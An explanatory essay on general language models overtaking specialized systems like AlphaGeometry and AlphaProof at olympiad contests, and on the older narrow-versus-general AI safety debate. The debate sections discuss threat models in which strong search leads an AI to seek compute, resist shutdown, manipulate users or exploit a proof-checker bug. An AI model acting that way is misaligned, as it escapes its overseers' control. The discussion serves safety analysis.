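# General language models overtaking specialized systems at olympiad mathematics and coding

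## The contests, the two kinds of system and the question

Mathematics and programming olympiads are contests in which students, and at some events adults, solve a handful of unfamiliar problems within a time limit. Developers of artificial intelligence use them as tests because the problems are hard and new, and the solutions can be checked. They have tried both specialized systems and general language models. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, built only for mathematics, reached silver-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), according to the company's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). A year later general language models, trained for many kinds of work, reached gold-medal level at the IMO, and by 2026 such models had won or tied for first place at several mathematics and programming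 contests.

The change bears on an older argument about whether developers should build narrow or general AI. Some people have hoped that narrow systems could do valuable work well and cheaply enough that nobody would need to build general ones. How much the contests add to that argument depends on what a medal measures and what "narrow" means.

### How the contests work

The IMO is an annual contest for school students, with up to six from each country. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two consecutive days. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, they may bring rulers and compasses but no books, calculators or computers, and each problem is marked in whole points up to 7, for a maximum total of 42. Contestants must write complete proofs, not just correct answers. The leaders of the contestant's own team and markers supplied by the host country read each script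 separately, then meet to agree on a score.

At most about half the contestants win a medal, and golds, silvers and bronzes are awarded in the ratio 1:2:3, so roughly one contestant in twelve wins gold. In 2024, gold required 29 points, and 58 of 609 contestants reached that score. A "gold-level" score therefore puts a machine in about the top tenth of a field of very good schoolchildren, but it doesn't establish how the machine compares with the best of them.

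The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the programming counterpart. On each of two days, contestants have five hours to solve three tasks worth 100 points each. They write programs in C++, which a grading system runs on hidden test cases under time and memory limits. Each task has subtasks, such as the same problem with smaller inputs, so a slow or incomplete program can still earn points. A program's score on a subtask is its worst score on any test case in it, but the contestant keeps the best score for each subtask across all submissions. In an example from the IOI's 2026 rules, one program earns 30 points on the first subtask and 10 on the second, another earns 0 and 40, and the contestant gets 70, although each program totals only 40.

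Contestants may submit 50 times per task, and they see their score on each subtask after every submission. That is a generous limit for a system that can write hundreds of programs. The gold threshold varies a lot with the difficulty of the problems. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 438.3 points out of 600 in 2025 and 361.12 in 2026, so raw scores from different years are not directly comparable.

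University students compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). At its World Finals, teams of three share one computer for five hours, and judges accept or reject each program with no partial credit. Teams rank by the number of problems solved and then by total time. Each rejected attempt at a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes, so solving a problem 100 minutes into the contest on the third try adds 140 minutes to the team's total. Medals depend on rank alone, with gold for the top four teams. In 2025, silver went to teams in fifth through eighth place and bronze to those in ninth through twelfth. Under the ICPC rules for the November 2026 finals, silver extends to tenth place and bronze to twentieth.

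Codeforces is a website that holds live programming contests and gives each participant a rating, much as chess federations do with the Elo system. If two competitors have ratings A and B, the estimated chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400)).

Two contestants with equal ratings have the same chance of finishing ahead of each other, and a contestant with a 400-point lead has a 10 in 11 chance. Problems are rated on the same scale, so a contestant rated 2000 has an even chance of solving a 2000-rated problem they haven't seen before.

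A language model has no such history of contests, so researchers estimate its rating in different ways. Quan, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *CodeElo*, submitted models' programs to Codeforces, worked out where each model would have ranked among the humans in a contest, and calculated the rating that fits that rank. Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, instead treated each submission separately and found the rating that best explains which were accepted and which were rejected, given each problem's difficulty. Codeforces also awards points for speed. Quan and colleagues assumed that a model answers within the first minute, and allowed it eight attempts. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more cautious method, which allows ten attempts but gives the model the time score of the median human who solved the same problem after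 the same number of failures. By OpenAI's figures, a rating of 1673 is at the 89th percentile of participants and 2724 is at the 99.8th. Because these methods differ, ratings from two laboratories are only loosely comparable, and a gap of 50 points between them may be meaningless.

The Japanese site AtCoder holds a yearly final with two divisions. For each division, it invites the twelve contestants with the best results from the previous year. In the algorithm division, every problem has a right answer, and harder problems are worth more points. The five tasks in *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* ranged from 900 to 2,500 points. Contestants with equal points are ranked by time, with five minutes added for each wrong attempt.

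The heuristic division instead sets a single problem whose best answer nobody can compute in reasonable time. Sakana AI's *Towards Automating Long-Horizon Algorithm Engineering for Hard Optimization Problems* describes the true optima of such problems as "computationally out of reach". A typical problem is planning routes for a fleet of vans, where any plan that delivers all the parcels is valid and the shortest one wins. The 2025 final lasted ten hours, and the 2026 final ran over two days. Contestants could resubmit every five minutes without penalty, but under the rules of AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* the final ranking came from fresh inputs, so nobody could win by tuning a program to the provisional ones. Both 2026 finals included an exhibition match against an agent from OpenAI, and AtCoder offered an extra 600,000 yen, the "Humanity Prevails Award", to a human who beat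 it and came first.

### The machinery

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Given "the sum of two odd numbers is", a good one puts nearly all its probability on "even". It writes a proof or a computer program the same way, one fragment at a time.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to produce whatever scored well. Ficek and colleagues trained one of their models this way on programming problems. They ran each program it wrote and gave a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 for anything less. The model made 16 attempts at each problem. It learned nothing from problems where all 16 succeeded or all 16 failed, because the method works by comparing good attempts with bad ones.

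A chain of thought is the working that a model writes out before its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, it might write that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68 before answering 408. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought, in which it can find an error, go back and try another approach.

Test-time compute is computation spent on a problem after training has ended, either by thinking for longer or by making more attempts. A model that solves a problem on 5% of independent attempts has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50. But the correct attempt still has to be identified. At the IOI, the contest's grader does this for up to 50 submissions per task. An IMO contestant hands in one script, so a system under the same rules has to pick out its best proof without help.

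The *harness* is the program that organizes all this around a model, and a *verifier* is whatever judges a candidate solution (a set of tests, a proof checker, a second model trained to grade). GenCorrect, the harness of Ficek and colleagues, has the model write up to 200 programs for an IOI task and submits ten that differ from one another. It then passes the subtask scores back to the model for another round, and five rounds use all 50 submissions.

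Mathematics has a further choice, between two sorts of proof. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. A *natural-language proof* runs: write the numbers as 2m and 2n; their sum is 2(m + n), which is even. A human or another model has to read that and decide whether it holds. A *formal proof* is in a language that a computer can check step by step. In Lean, the language that AlphaProof used, the same claim and its proof look like this:

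`example (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) : Even (a + b) := ha.add hb`

The text before `:=` states the claim, and the few characters after it refer to a fact in Lean's mathematical library that proves the claim. Lean then checks the line and either accepts or rejects it.

Both kinds of system have drawbacks. Google DeepMind noted in 2024 that models working in prose can produce plausible but false steps, though they have vastly more text to learn from, while humans have written very little formal mathematics. A formal system also needs each problem translated into formal language. People did this by hand for the 2024 IMO; when a machine does it, it is called *autoformalization*. Lean guarantees only that a proof is correct for the formal statement it receives, so if the translation changed the problem, a valid proof may not solve the original.

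### Four ways of being specialized

With these parts in view, "specialized" turns out to cover at least four properties, and they come apart.

A system can be specialized in its training data and reward. Ficek and colleagues further trained two general models on solutions to programming problems from a collection of 22,000, and rewarded the smaller one only for working code. A system can also be specialized in the language it works in. For example, a prover that reads only Lean cannot start on a question written in English. The search procedure can be specialized too, as when a harness contains rules about IOI subtasks that would make no sense for a legal brief. Finally, a system can be specialized in the range of tasks it can do once finished, however it was made.

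Suppose a company trains a general language model for another month on olympiad geometry alone, with a reward for each proof that a grader accepts. The recent data and reward are now about as narrow as they can be, but the model still reads and writes ordinary English, has no special search procedure, and can still draft a contract, perhaps a little worse than before. The company then adds a harness that tries every way of drawing one extra line in a figure and has the model continue from each. The search is now narrow too, and useless outside geometry, but the model can still draft contracts without the harness.

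Three labels are enough to describe the contest record. A *specialized system* has training, an input language or a search procedure that its developers built for one domain, and it is of no use outside that domain. A *general model* is a language model trained for many kinds of task that enters a contest with little or no change. An *adapted model* is a general model with further training or a purpose-built procedure for one kind of contest. The company's geometry model is an adapted model, with or without its harness. Applying these labels reliably depends on what developers disclose. Ficek and colleagues complain that existing systems are often closed, or combine changes in data, training, model size and test-time compute, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell which component led to the medal. When a company calls its winning model general but publishes nothing about how it trained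 it, the only evidence for the label is the company's own claim.

### Capable and competitive

A system is capable if it can do the work, and competitive if someone who needs the work done would still choose it, or pay to build it, given the alternatives. A narrow system can be superhuman but uncompetitive because a general model does the same work as well at little extra cost.

Some invented figures show how this can happen. A specialized geometry prover costs $20 million to build and $1 a problem to run. A general model solves the same problems at $10 each, but its developer has already built it for other customers and purposes, so geometry adds no development cost. The specialized prover pays for itself only after about 2.2 million problems, and few fields have that many. The calculation changes if the buyer needs a guarantee that only a formal checker can give, or if the general model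 needs a costly harness of its own.

The *competitive case for narrow systems* is the claim that their advantages outweigh their disadvantages often enough for developers to do without general planners. A general planner carries out *open-ended plan search*, which means it looks for any course of action in the world that might achieve a goal, whereas a theorem prover looks only for moves within a fixed problem. People who worry about general planners would like the claim to be true. Contest results can weaken it by showing that general models can do what once required a specialized system. However, a model that writes excellent proofs is not necessarily a planner, so whether it can plan needs separate evidence.

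Medals are also a poor guide to the resources a system used. The rules limit time and submissions, but they don't limit hardware in a way that would put a machine on equal terms with a student. In 2024 Google DeepMind's systems took up to three days on some problems, while students had two sessions of four and a half hours. Ficek and colleagues kept to the IOI's time limit in 2026, but they used up to 760 NVIDIA GB300 processors at once, and they caution against reading their score as an equal-resource comparison with the human contestants.

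## The argument over narrow and general systems before 2024

The hope that narrow systems could make general planners unnecessary is older than the contest results. It grew out of a debate about AI risk that began around 2011 over whether a powerful AI has to act in the world or could just give advice.

### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI that advises people instead of acting for them. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one for a driver to take or ignore. The pseudonymous writer Gwern quotes his definition in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Under that definition, a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximize some parameter, given certain data. The tool then displays the calculation in a form that people can use, while the agent carries out the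 action. Karnofsky thought almost all existing software could work as a tool, including the chess engine Rybka, since an engine can use the same calculation to show a player its analysis or to play the move itself.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed "oracle" AIs, which only answer questions, and "tool" AIs in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Gwern's summary, Bostrom granted that people can easily confine an oracle and that some answers are easy to check even when they are hard to find. Formal proofs are one example. But he warned that an oracle's answers might manipulate its users into asking easier questions, and that people could misuse even a safe oracle. He also warned that once a tool is capable enough, its search starts to find "creative" plans, some of them dangerous.

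The post *Tools want to become agents* summarizes the worry. Suppose someone asks an AI tool for the best plan to reach a goal with the resources they control. Those resources include the AI itself, which may be better at the work than anything else they own, so the best plan may be to let the AI carry it out.

Gwern was more interested in performance. Part of his case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law. If a human takes up a fraction f of the time in a process, speeding up everything else can make the whole process at most 1/f times faster. For example, if human review causes half the delay in a trading system, speeding up the rest can at most double the system's speed. He also points to "advanced chess", in which humans play with engine help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. Later the players mostly picked from the engine's suggestions,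 and from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

He also argues that agents will be better at thinking. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to work on a question and which outside sources to consult, and good choices improve its answers. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, provided that it can learn when acting doesn't help, because an agent that only communicates is a tool.

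Gwern's argument does not imply that general systems beat narrow ones. A Go program that learns by playing against itself takes actions, explores and decides where to spend its computation, so it has most of the advantages he describes, even though it knows only Go. The system he considers weaker is a passive predictor whose suggestions a human carries out. His argument is a good reason to expect contest systems that search and retry to beat systems that answer at once, but it is no reason to expect a language model to beat a theorem prover.

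### Bounded services and general methods

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Drexler (2019) objected to the usual picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. He started from how people develop AI, which is to take a task, define a space of possible solutions and an objective, and optimize until they have a system that does the task. He called such a system a service, which the Alignment Forum's reference page *AI Services (CAIS)* defines as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. General intelligence would then belong to the whole collection of services, including services for developing new ones. Agents would be one product among many. In a line quoted in *Comprehensive AI services*, Drexler denies that agents are "a natural or necessary engine of progress".

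An olympiad entry under this plan might use one service to translate the problem into Lean, another to search for a proof and a third to check it. No service would have an objective beyond its own step. If the contest added a new kind of problem, a development service would train a new prover for it.

Large language models do not fit this picture well. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, a post written more than four years after the report, criticizes Drexler for neglecting foundation models, which developers train once on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The post interprets the report as implying that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, but acknowledges that Drexler may not have meant this. Drexler's restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, incorporates language models and keeps the central idea that general intelligence can be a property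 of a flexible system of services.

A service doesn't have to be a narrow system. A general model that receives one theorem, works on it for an hour and stops is providing a bounded service. The success of general models at olympiads therefore counts against having a separate system for each task, but not against Drexler's preference for bounded tasks.

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Rich Sutton drew on seventy years of AI research to argue that general methods that use growing amounts of computation eventually beat methods built on human knowledge of a field. Researchers who wrote their own understanding of chess, Go or speech into their programs made progress for a while, but those programs later lost to ones that used search and learning on bigger computers.

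The general methods Sutton recommends in "The Bitter Lesson" have produced many specialized systems, so the essay does not imply that general models will overtake specialized ones. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on massive search and could only play chess. A prover that learns from millions of its own attempts in Lean also follows Sutton's advice, but it is useless outside mathematics. "The Bitter Lesson" is an argument against hand-written contest strategies, and much less an argument against narrow training data or a narrow range of tasks.

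### Whether hard problems require dangerous search

In September 2021, AI researcher Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky took up Bostrom's worry about creative plans in more detail in a long written debate. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. The two men disagreed about whether an AI can become very good at hard intellectual work without also becoming good at pursuing goals in the world.

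Yudkowsky described the kind of thinking that concerned him as a search for an input that leads to a high-scoring result. In symbols, the system looks for an action a that makes S(R(a)) as large as possible, where R gives the action's result and S scores it. In chess, a is a move, R covers the rules and the opponent's replies, and S measures how good the resulting position is. In theorem proving, a is a step in a proof, R gives what is left to prove, and S is highest when nothing is left. For a system planning actions in the world, R is how the world responds, including its people, money and computers.

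Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and more computers, and with nobody able to switch the system off. A strong enough search over actions in the world will therefore tend to find strategies that secure these advantages, even if nobody has given the system a desire for power. Yudkowsky asked people to imagine a mindless time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to the most paperclips. It would be as dangerous as a scheming mind, because the danger comes from what the outputs do.

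Ngo thought mathematics was a promising exception. He imagined training one AI to set problems and another to solve them, and thought the solver could become far better than any human at proving theorems while having no goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that Ngo was probably underestimating how much theorem proving has in common with other kinds of thinking, because humans prove theorems with faculties that evolved for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another. He gave the analogy of a system trained to drive only red cars, which would also be able to drive blue ones because the two skills are nearly the same.

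Yet he conceded that a superhuman formal theorem prover without agency was plausible, and would be much easier to build than a safe AI for most other purposes. Human mathematicians pursue goals, such as proving smaller results on the way to a theorem, and he thought an artificial one would need an outer search to direct it, like the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero. But he thought this search might be powerful enough without the system reflecting on itself. If a single machine-readable proof could somehow save the world, he said, he would start work on that immediately.

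Yudkowsky and Ngo disagreed more about what comes after mathematics. Yudkowsky said that science requires hypotheses about the real world, and often experiments, and that designing an experiment is already a form of planning. He also called writing AI code especially dangerous. Ngo answered that understanding of the world and influence over it both come in degrees. A system trained on experiments lasting a few days might be excellent at them and still lose track of what it was doing over a month, because its training had never rewarded long-term memory.

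Chess engines are the standard counterexample to the claim that powerful search is dangerous. They search more extensively than any human can, yet none has ever tried to acquire more hardware. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, written after the debate, Ngo adds Go, StarCraft, Dota and protein folding to the list of grand challenges met by systems with very little generality. He expected the pattern to continue until AI was superhuman at theorem proving, programming, many other white-collar jobs and many kinds of scientific research.

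The reply is that these systems search a closed problem. A chess engine can choose only legal moves and a Lean prover can choose only proof steps, so neither can buy a server or bribe the person who runs the checker. Their failure to do such things is therefore not evidence about what an equally strong search would find if those actions were available. Yudkowsky said that pure mathematics lacks an important structural property because it doesn't describe anything on Earth. When Ngo asked what separates human-level chess players from "human-level galaxy-colonisers", Yudkowsky named generality across domains, which comes from the ability to learn new domains.

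I think the reply is right within its scope. The chess engine refutes the idea that strong search is dangerous in every setting, but it isn't evidence that a strong planner would be safe, even one that only writes plans for humans to read, which Ngo suggested as a safer design. Yudkowsky saw no obvious gain in safety from having humans relay the output, since the system has already done the search. He granted that a planner built to consider only hypothetical situations might be noticeably less dangerous, but it would become the dangerous kind as soon as someone asked it to plan for the real world.

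Yudkowsky and Ngo had come to disagree little about mathematics. Yudkowsky commented on Ngo's document that he could easily imagine an AI proving the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, before anything catastrophic happened. He did not extend this to designing nanomachinery, which he considered a different order of problem. An olympiad medal could therefore not have settled their argument, whether a narrow or a general system won it.

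In 2021 the leading language model was OpenAI's GPT-3, which Yudkowsky and Ngo both regarded as lacking agency. Yudkowsky doubted that the first dangerous AI would look like GPT-3, partly because nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as they could with the game-playing program MuZero. Reasoning models do improve when they think for longer, so language models now differ less from MuZero in this respect. Ngo said he would be much less optimistic if language models could learn to reason only after training in complex reinforcement-learning environments. GPT-3 could already do some reasoning without such training, but reinforcement learning is now a standard part of how developers make models reason well.

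### Two claims that people run together

The case for narrow AI is that narrow systems can compete with general ones, and that they are safer because they do not make plans about the wider world.

The safety claim and the competitive case could each be true without the other. *AGI isn't just a technology* accepts something like the safety claim, describing a chess program as having only limited agency. But it rejects the competitive case, agreeing with Gwern that people will build full agents anyway because agents can do things. A narrow system could also be competitive but unsafe, because its domain can still be part of the open world. A trading program that knows only about markets might outperform every general rival, but its trades involve other people's money. Gwern mentions Knight Capital, a trading firm whose losses mounted while its staff struggled to work out what had gone wrong.

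To test the safety claim, researchers could greatly enlarge a prover trained only on Lean and run it on a computer with an open network connection. The claim would gain support if the prover produced only proof steps, and more if researchers found no internal representation of its operators or hardware. The claim would be weakened if the prover tried to get extra computing time, or if a little further training made it a capable planner in business or hacking, as Yudkowsky's example of the blue car implies. A prover that exploited a bug in Lean would be harder to interpret, because it might have found by chance an odd move that the checker accepted, without representing anything outside the proof.

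The competitive case for specialized systems needs different evidence. It is stronger if a specialized system solves more problems than contemporary general models at the same cost, or saves enough money per problem to recover the cost of building it. It is weaker if an unmodified general model does equally well, or if removing the specialized parts of a winning system makes little difference. General models adapted to olympiad problems fall between these cases. If most of such a model's success comes from months of training on those problems, specialization is still worth paying for, even though the result is a general model.

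Contest results bear directly only on the competitive case. A language model winning a medal doesn't make theorem provers any less safe. It also doesn't show that the model plans over the world, since the model, like the provers, was working on closed problems.

It would be worrying if narrow systems were safer than general ones but could not compete with them, because developers would then have a commercial reason to build the more dangerous kind. If narrow systems were no safer, their failure to compete would matter much less. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 to build only narrow or non-agentic AI depend on such systems being both safer and competitive.

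### The bet on an olympiad gold

Forecasts made before the contests give some idea of how surprising the results were. The best known came from a November 2021 exchange between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano (2022) recorded their predictions in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025, under contest time limits and with the system complete before the contest began. He gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, usually problem 6 under his rule, in one of those years. Yudkowsky had put the chance of a gold at 16% or more, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

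Both men thought a gold unlikely, but others were less doubtful. One commenter on the post put the chance at 30%, and another believed that most people working in deep learning would put it above 16%. On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, an early trader reported betting the price down from 58% to 40%.

The stakes were "epistemic credit", measured in bits. If the event happened, Yudkowsky would gain 1 bit, or log₂(16/8), because he had given it a 16% probability and Christiano 8%. If it didn't, Christiano would gain about an eighth of a bit, or log₂(92/84), because he had given that outcome 92% and Yudkowsky 84%. Christiano also said in advance that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very abrupt rise in AI capabilities, from 30% to perhaps 50%. But he described the bet as mostly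 a test of one intuition about a field he had never worked in, with little bearing on deep facts about intelligence.

Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would judge the outcome in a comment on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He would accept formal or natural-language proofs produced within the contest's daily time limits, but would give no partial credit. A company could divide its computing power among a hundred approaches and have the system choose one answer, but it couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best. This left the deadline unsettled, because Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025, while Christiano's forecast was for a system that existed before the contest.

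According to a comment under the original post, the market resolved to yes, and Christiano confirmed this. The forecast about the hardest problem had a different outcome in 2025. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that the five problems AI systems solved that year were all significantly easier than the hardest one AlphaProof had solved in 2024, while the one they failed was significantly harder. Christiano had said that a gold without the hardest problems would shift his view in the same direction, but somewhat less.

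In his comment on the market, he also recalled that his main concern had been that a more traditional automated theorem prover, such as OpenAI's gpt-f, would win gold in a year when 28 points or fewer were enough. He thought an AI might solve the two easiest problems, geometry problems, and certain standard types of inequalities and equations, and he estimated that this would be enough for gold in 10 to 20% of years. He considered it very unlikely that a language model could solve hard combinatorics problems that call for an improvised idea. He noted that the 2024 results had matched these expectations fairly well.

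A commenter on the original post, who had served on the jury of another olympiad, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, argued that five of the six problems at the 2015 IMO were of types that a dedicated program might handle. Such a program could have scored 35 out of 42 without being close to solving the sixth. The commenter thought Christiano's two probabilities could be close together only if the bet were restricted to general problem-solvers, because the builders of a specialized system could give it a separate solver for each familiar type of problem.

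## AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof: specialized mathematics systems reach silver in 2024

Google DeepMind's entry for the 2024 IMO was close to what that commenter had in mind, since it used AlphaGeometry 2 for the geometry problem and AlphaProof for the other five. Both are specialized systems, though AlphaGeometry 2 is much narrower.

### How AlphaGeometry finds a proof

Researchers have been writing programs that prove geometry theorems since the 1950s. The main obstacle has always been the auxiliary construction, an extra point or line that the problem doesn't mention but the proof needs. There are infinitely many possible constructions, and older programs chose among them using hand-written rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu et al., 2024) replaced these rules with a small language model.

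AlphaGeometry alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies a fixed list of deduction rules to the facts in the problem, adds the conclusions to those facts, and repeats. If it runs out of new conclusions before reaching the goal, the language model proposes one more point, and the engine starts again on the larger diagram.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the system's own language with the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides also has two equal angles. The starting facts are `triangle a b c; a b = a c`, which means that ABC is a triangle with AB = AC. The goal, written after a question mark, is `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, which means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The engine stalls with so few facts, so the language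 model proposes a point D, the midpoint of BC. This gives the engine two new facts, that BD = DC and that D lies on BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three pairs of equal sides (AB = AC, BD = DC, and the shared side AD), so they are congruent and their angles at B and C are equal. Because D lies on BC, these are the two angles in the goal.

Harder proofs involve long chains of equal angles and ratios, which the engine handles with linear algebra. It writes equal angles as a linear equation, and it makes equal ratios linear by taking logarithms, so AB : CD = EF : GH becomes log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous linear equations, then shows which other equalities follow.

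Trinh and colleagues had almost no human proofs in a suitable format to train the language model on, so they generated proofs by computer. They created nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, ran the engine on each, and traced every conclusion back to the facts it depended on. Suppose a random diagram contains a triangle ABC, a point H with BH perpendicular to AC and CH perpendicular to AB, and two other points, D and E. The engine proves that HA is perpendicular to BC, and its proof uses D and E. The theorem can be stated without D and E, so the researchers moved them out of the problem and into the proof. A model trained on many such examples learns to supply the missing points. After removing duplicates, the researchers had 100 million theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs used at least one extra point.

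Unlike a chatbot, the resulting language model was trained only on these synthetic proofs. It has just 151 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a vocabulary of 757 symbols. The model can often be wrong, because AlphaGeometry keeps up to 512 alternative sets of constructions at a time during a search of up to 16 rounds, and the engine discards any from which it can't prove anything.

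### How much the language model added

Trinh and colleagues tested AlphaGeometry on 30 IMO problems from 2000 onwards that its language could express, and it solved 25. The best earlier program, which used Wu's method, solved 10 within a limit of 48 hours per problem. Wu's method turns a diagram into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points and decides the theorem by algebra. In theory it can settle all 30 problems, but it is slow on large ones. By converting contestants' marks into fractions of a problem, the researchers estimated that an average gold medalist would solve about 26.

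AlphaGeometry's proofs are also readable, unlike those of Wu's method. The coach of the US team recommended full marks for its solutions to the geometry problems of 2000 and 2015. Evan Chen, a former olympiad gold medalist who evaluated some of the output, called it "both verifiable and clean" in Understanding AI's *A DeepMind AI rivals the world's smartest high schoolers at geometry*.

The researchers also tested the engine with other sources of extra points. It solved 14 problems alone, 15 with suggestions from GPT-4, OpenAI's leading general model at the time, and 18 with hand-written rules. GPT-4 solved none when it wrote whole proofs in English. The specialized model added 11 problems to the engine's total, compared with one for GPT-4. This is among the cleanest comparisons of specialized and general models in the contest record, though it predates reasoning models.

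Later work makes AlphaGeometry's language model look less essential. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, found that the figure of 10 for earlier methods was too low. They solved 21 of the 30 problems without any language model by combining Wu's method with AlphaGeometry's deduction engine, and 27 by combining it with the full AlphaGeometry. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports that a program that added extra points at random solved 25, as many as AlphaGeometry, and that one that chose points by a few rules of thumb solved 28.

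If random points work as well as points from a model trained on 100 million theorems, much of AlphaGeometry's success comes from its deduction engine and the number of points it can try. That doesn't strengthen the case for general models, because the engine is also specialized for geometry.

### AlphaGeometry 2

The second version of AlphaGeometry improved nearly every part of the system. Chervonyi and colleagues first extended the language used to state problems. The original language could express 66% of IMO geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. It could not represent problems that involved finding an unknown angle, moving a point along a circle, or using an equation such as AB + CD = EF. Adding these raised coverage to 88%. The remaining 12% involve inequalities, solid geometry, non-linear equations or an arbitrary number of points.

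They also rewrote the engine. On a set of 25 hard problems, the old one took an average of 1,180 seconds to work out everything it could, and the new one took 3.4 seconds. The new engine can also handle two names for the same point, which helps when a fact can be hard to prove directly. Suppose lines a and b cross at X, and the task is to show that X lies on a certain circle. The language model may propose a point X′ where line a meets the circle. If the engine can show that X′ also lies on b, then X and X′ must be the same point, since two different lines cross only once. X is therefore on the circle.

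AlphaGeometry 2 runs several searches side by side, some deep and narrow, others shallow and wide. When one search proves a fact about the original diagram, it saves the fact to a shared database for the others to use. The system needed this much search. Using only the model's single most probable suggestion, with no search, it solved 2 of the 26 problems that required adding a point to the diagram. With 32 varied suggestions per problem, still without a search tree, it solved 9.

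AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 (84%) of 50 problems, which cover all the IMO geometry questions from 2000 to 2024, with a few split in two. The original system solved 27, and the researchers estimated that an average gold medalist would solve 40.9. Six of the eight problems that AlphaGeometry 2 missed could not be expressed in its language. The other two require techniques that its engine lacks, such as inversion, which can turn circles into lines. OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini Thinking, both reasoning models, solved none of the 50.

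The language model in AlphaGeometry 2 is "based on Gemini", Google's general model. It took its architecture and training pipeline from Gemini, but benefited only modestly from Gemini's earlier training. Chervonyi and colleagues trained some of their models from scratch on about 300 million synthetic theorems, and others by starting from a Gemini model already trained on mathematics in ordinary language. The models that started from Gemini solved no more problems than those trained from scratch. Translating all the training data into English made no difference either. Models with different training did propose slightly different points, so a combination of them solved more problems than any one alone.

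A general model's knowledge may have helped more in later work. *Achieving Olympiad-Level Geometry Large Language Model Agent via Complexity Boosting Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes InternGeometry, a language-model agent that solved 44 of the same 50 problems, including the two that AlphaGeometry 2's engine could not solve. It learned from 13,000 examples, about 0.004% of AlphaGeometry 2's training set. But it was still limited by this type of deduction engine, which cannot express most of the problems it failed to solve.

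### AlphaProof: a theorem as a one-player game

AlphaProof works in Lean, which covers far more of mathematics than AlphaGeometry's language. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) described its methods in November 2025, sixteen months after the contest. The paper treats proving a theorem as a one-player game. The position consists of what remains to be proved and the available facts. A move is a *tactic*, a short command that changes the position, and the game ends when nothing remains to be proved.

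Take the theorem that if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true:

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P := by
  constructor
  · exact h.2
  · exact h.1
```

The first line states the theorem and gives the name `h` to the assumption that P and Q hold. Each later line is one tactic, and Lean passes through these positions:

```
start                h : P ∧ Q  ⊢  Q ∧ P
after constructor    h : P ∧ Q  ⊢  Q    and    h : P ∧ Q  ⊢  P
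after exact h.2      h : P ∧ Q  ⊢  P
after exact h.1      nothing left to prove
```

In Lean, the symbol ⊢ separates the assumptions from the goal still to be proved. The tactic `constructor` splits the goal in two, and `exact h.2` proves the first half using the second part of the assumption `h`.

A chess player has a few dozen legal moves in a typical position, while a tactic can be any string of text that Lean accepts. AlphaProof therefore needs something to suggest sensible ones. Its *proof network*, with 3 billion parameters, reads the position and produces two things: a handful of promising tactics, and an estimate of how many steps remain. A tree search then decides which suggestions to pursue. In simplified form, it picks the tactic a with the highest value of

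Q(a) + c · p(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Here Q(a) is higher when fewer steps seem to remain after tactic a, and p(a) depends on the probability the network assigns to a. N is the number of times the search has visited this position, and n(a) is the number of times it has tried a. The second term favors tactics the search has rarely tried and shrinks as it tries them, so a good tactic can still be explored even if the network initially rates it as improbable. The method comes from AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. Yudkowsky had expected an artificial mathematician to need this kind of outer search.

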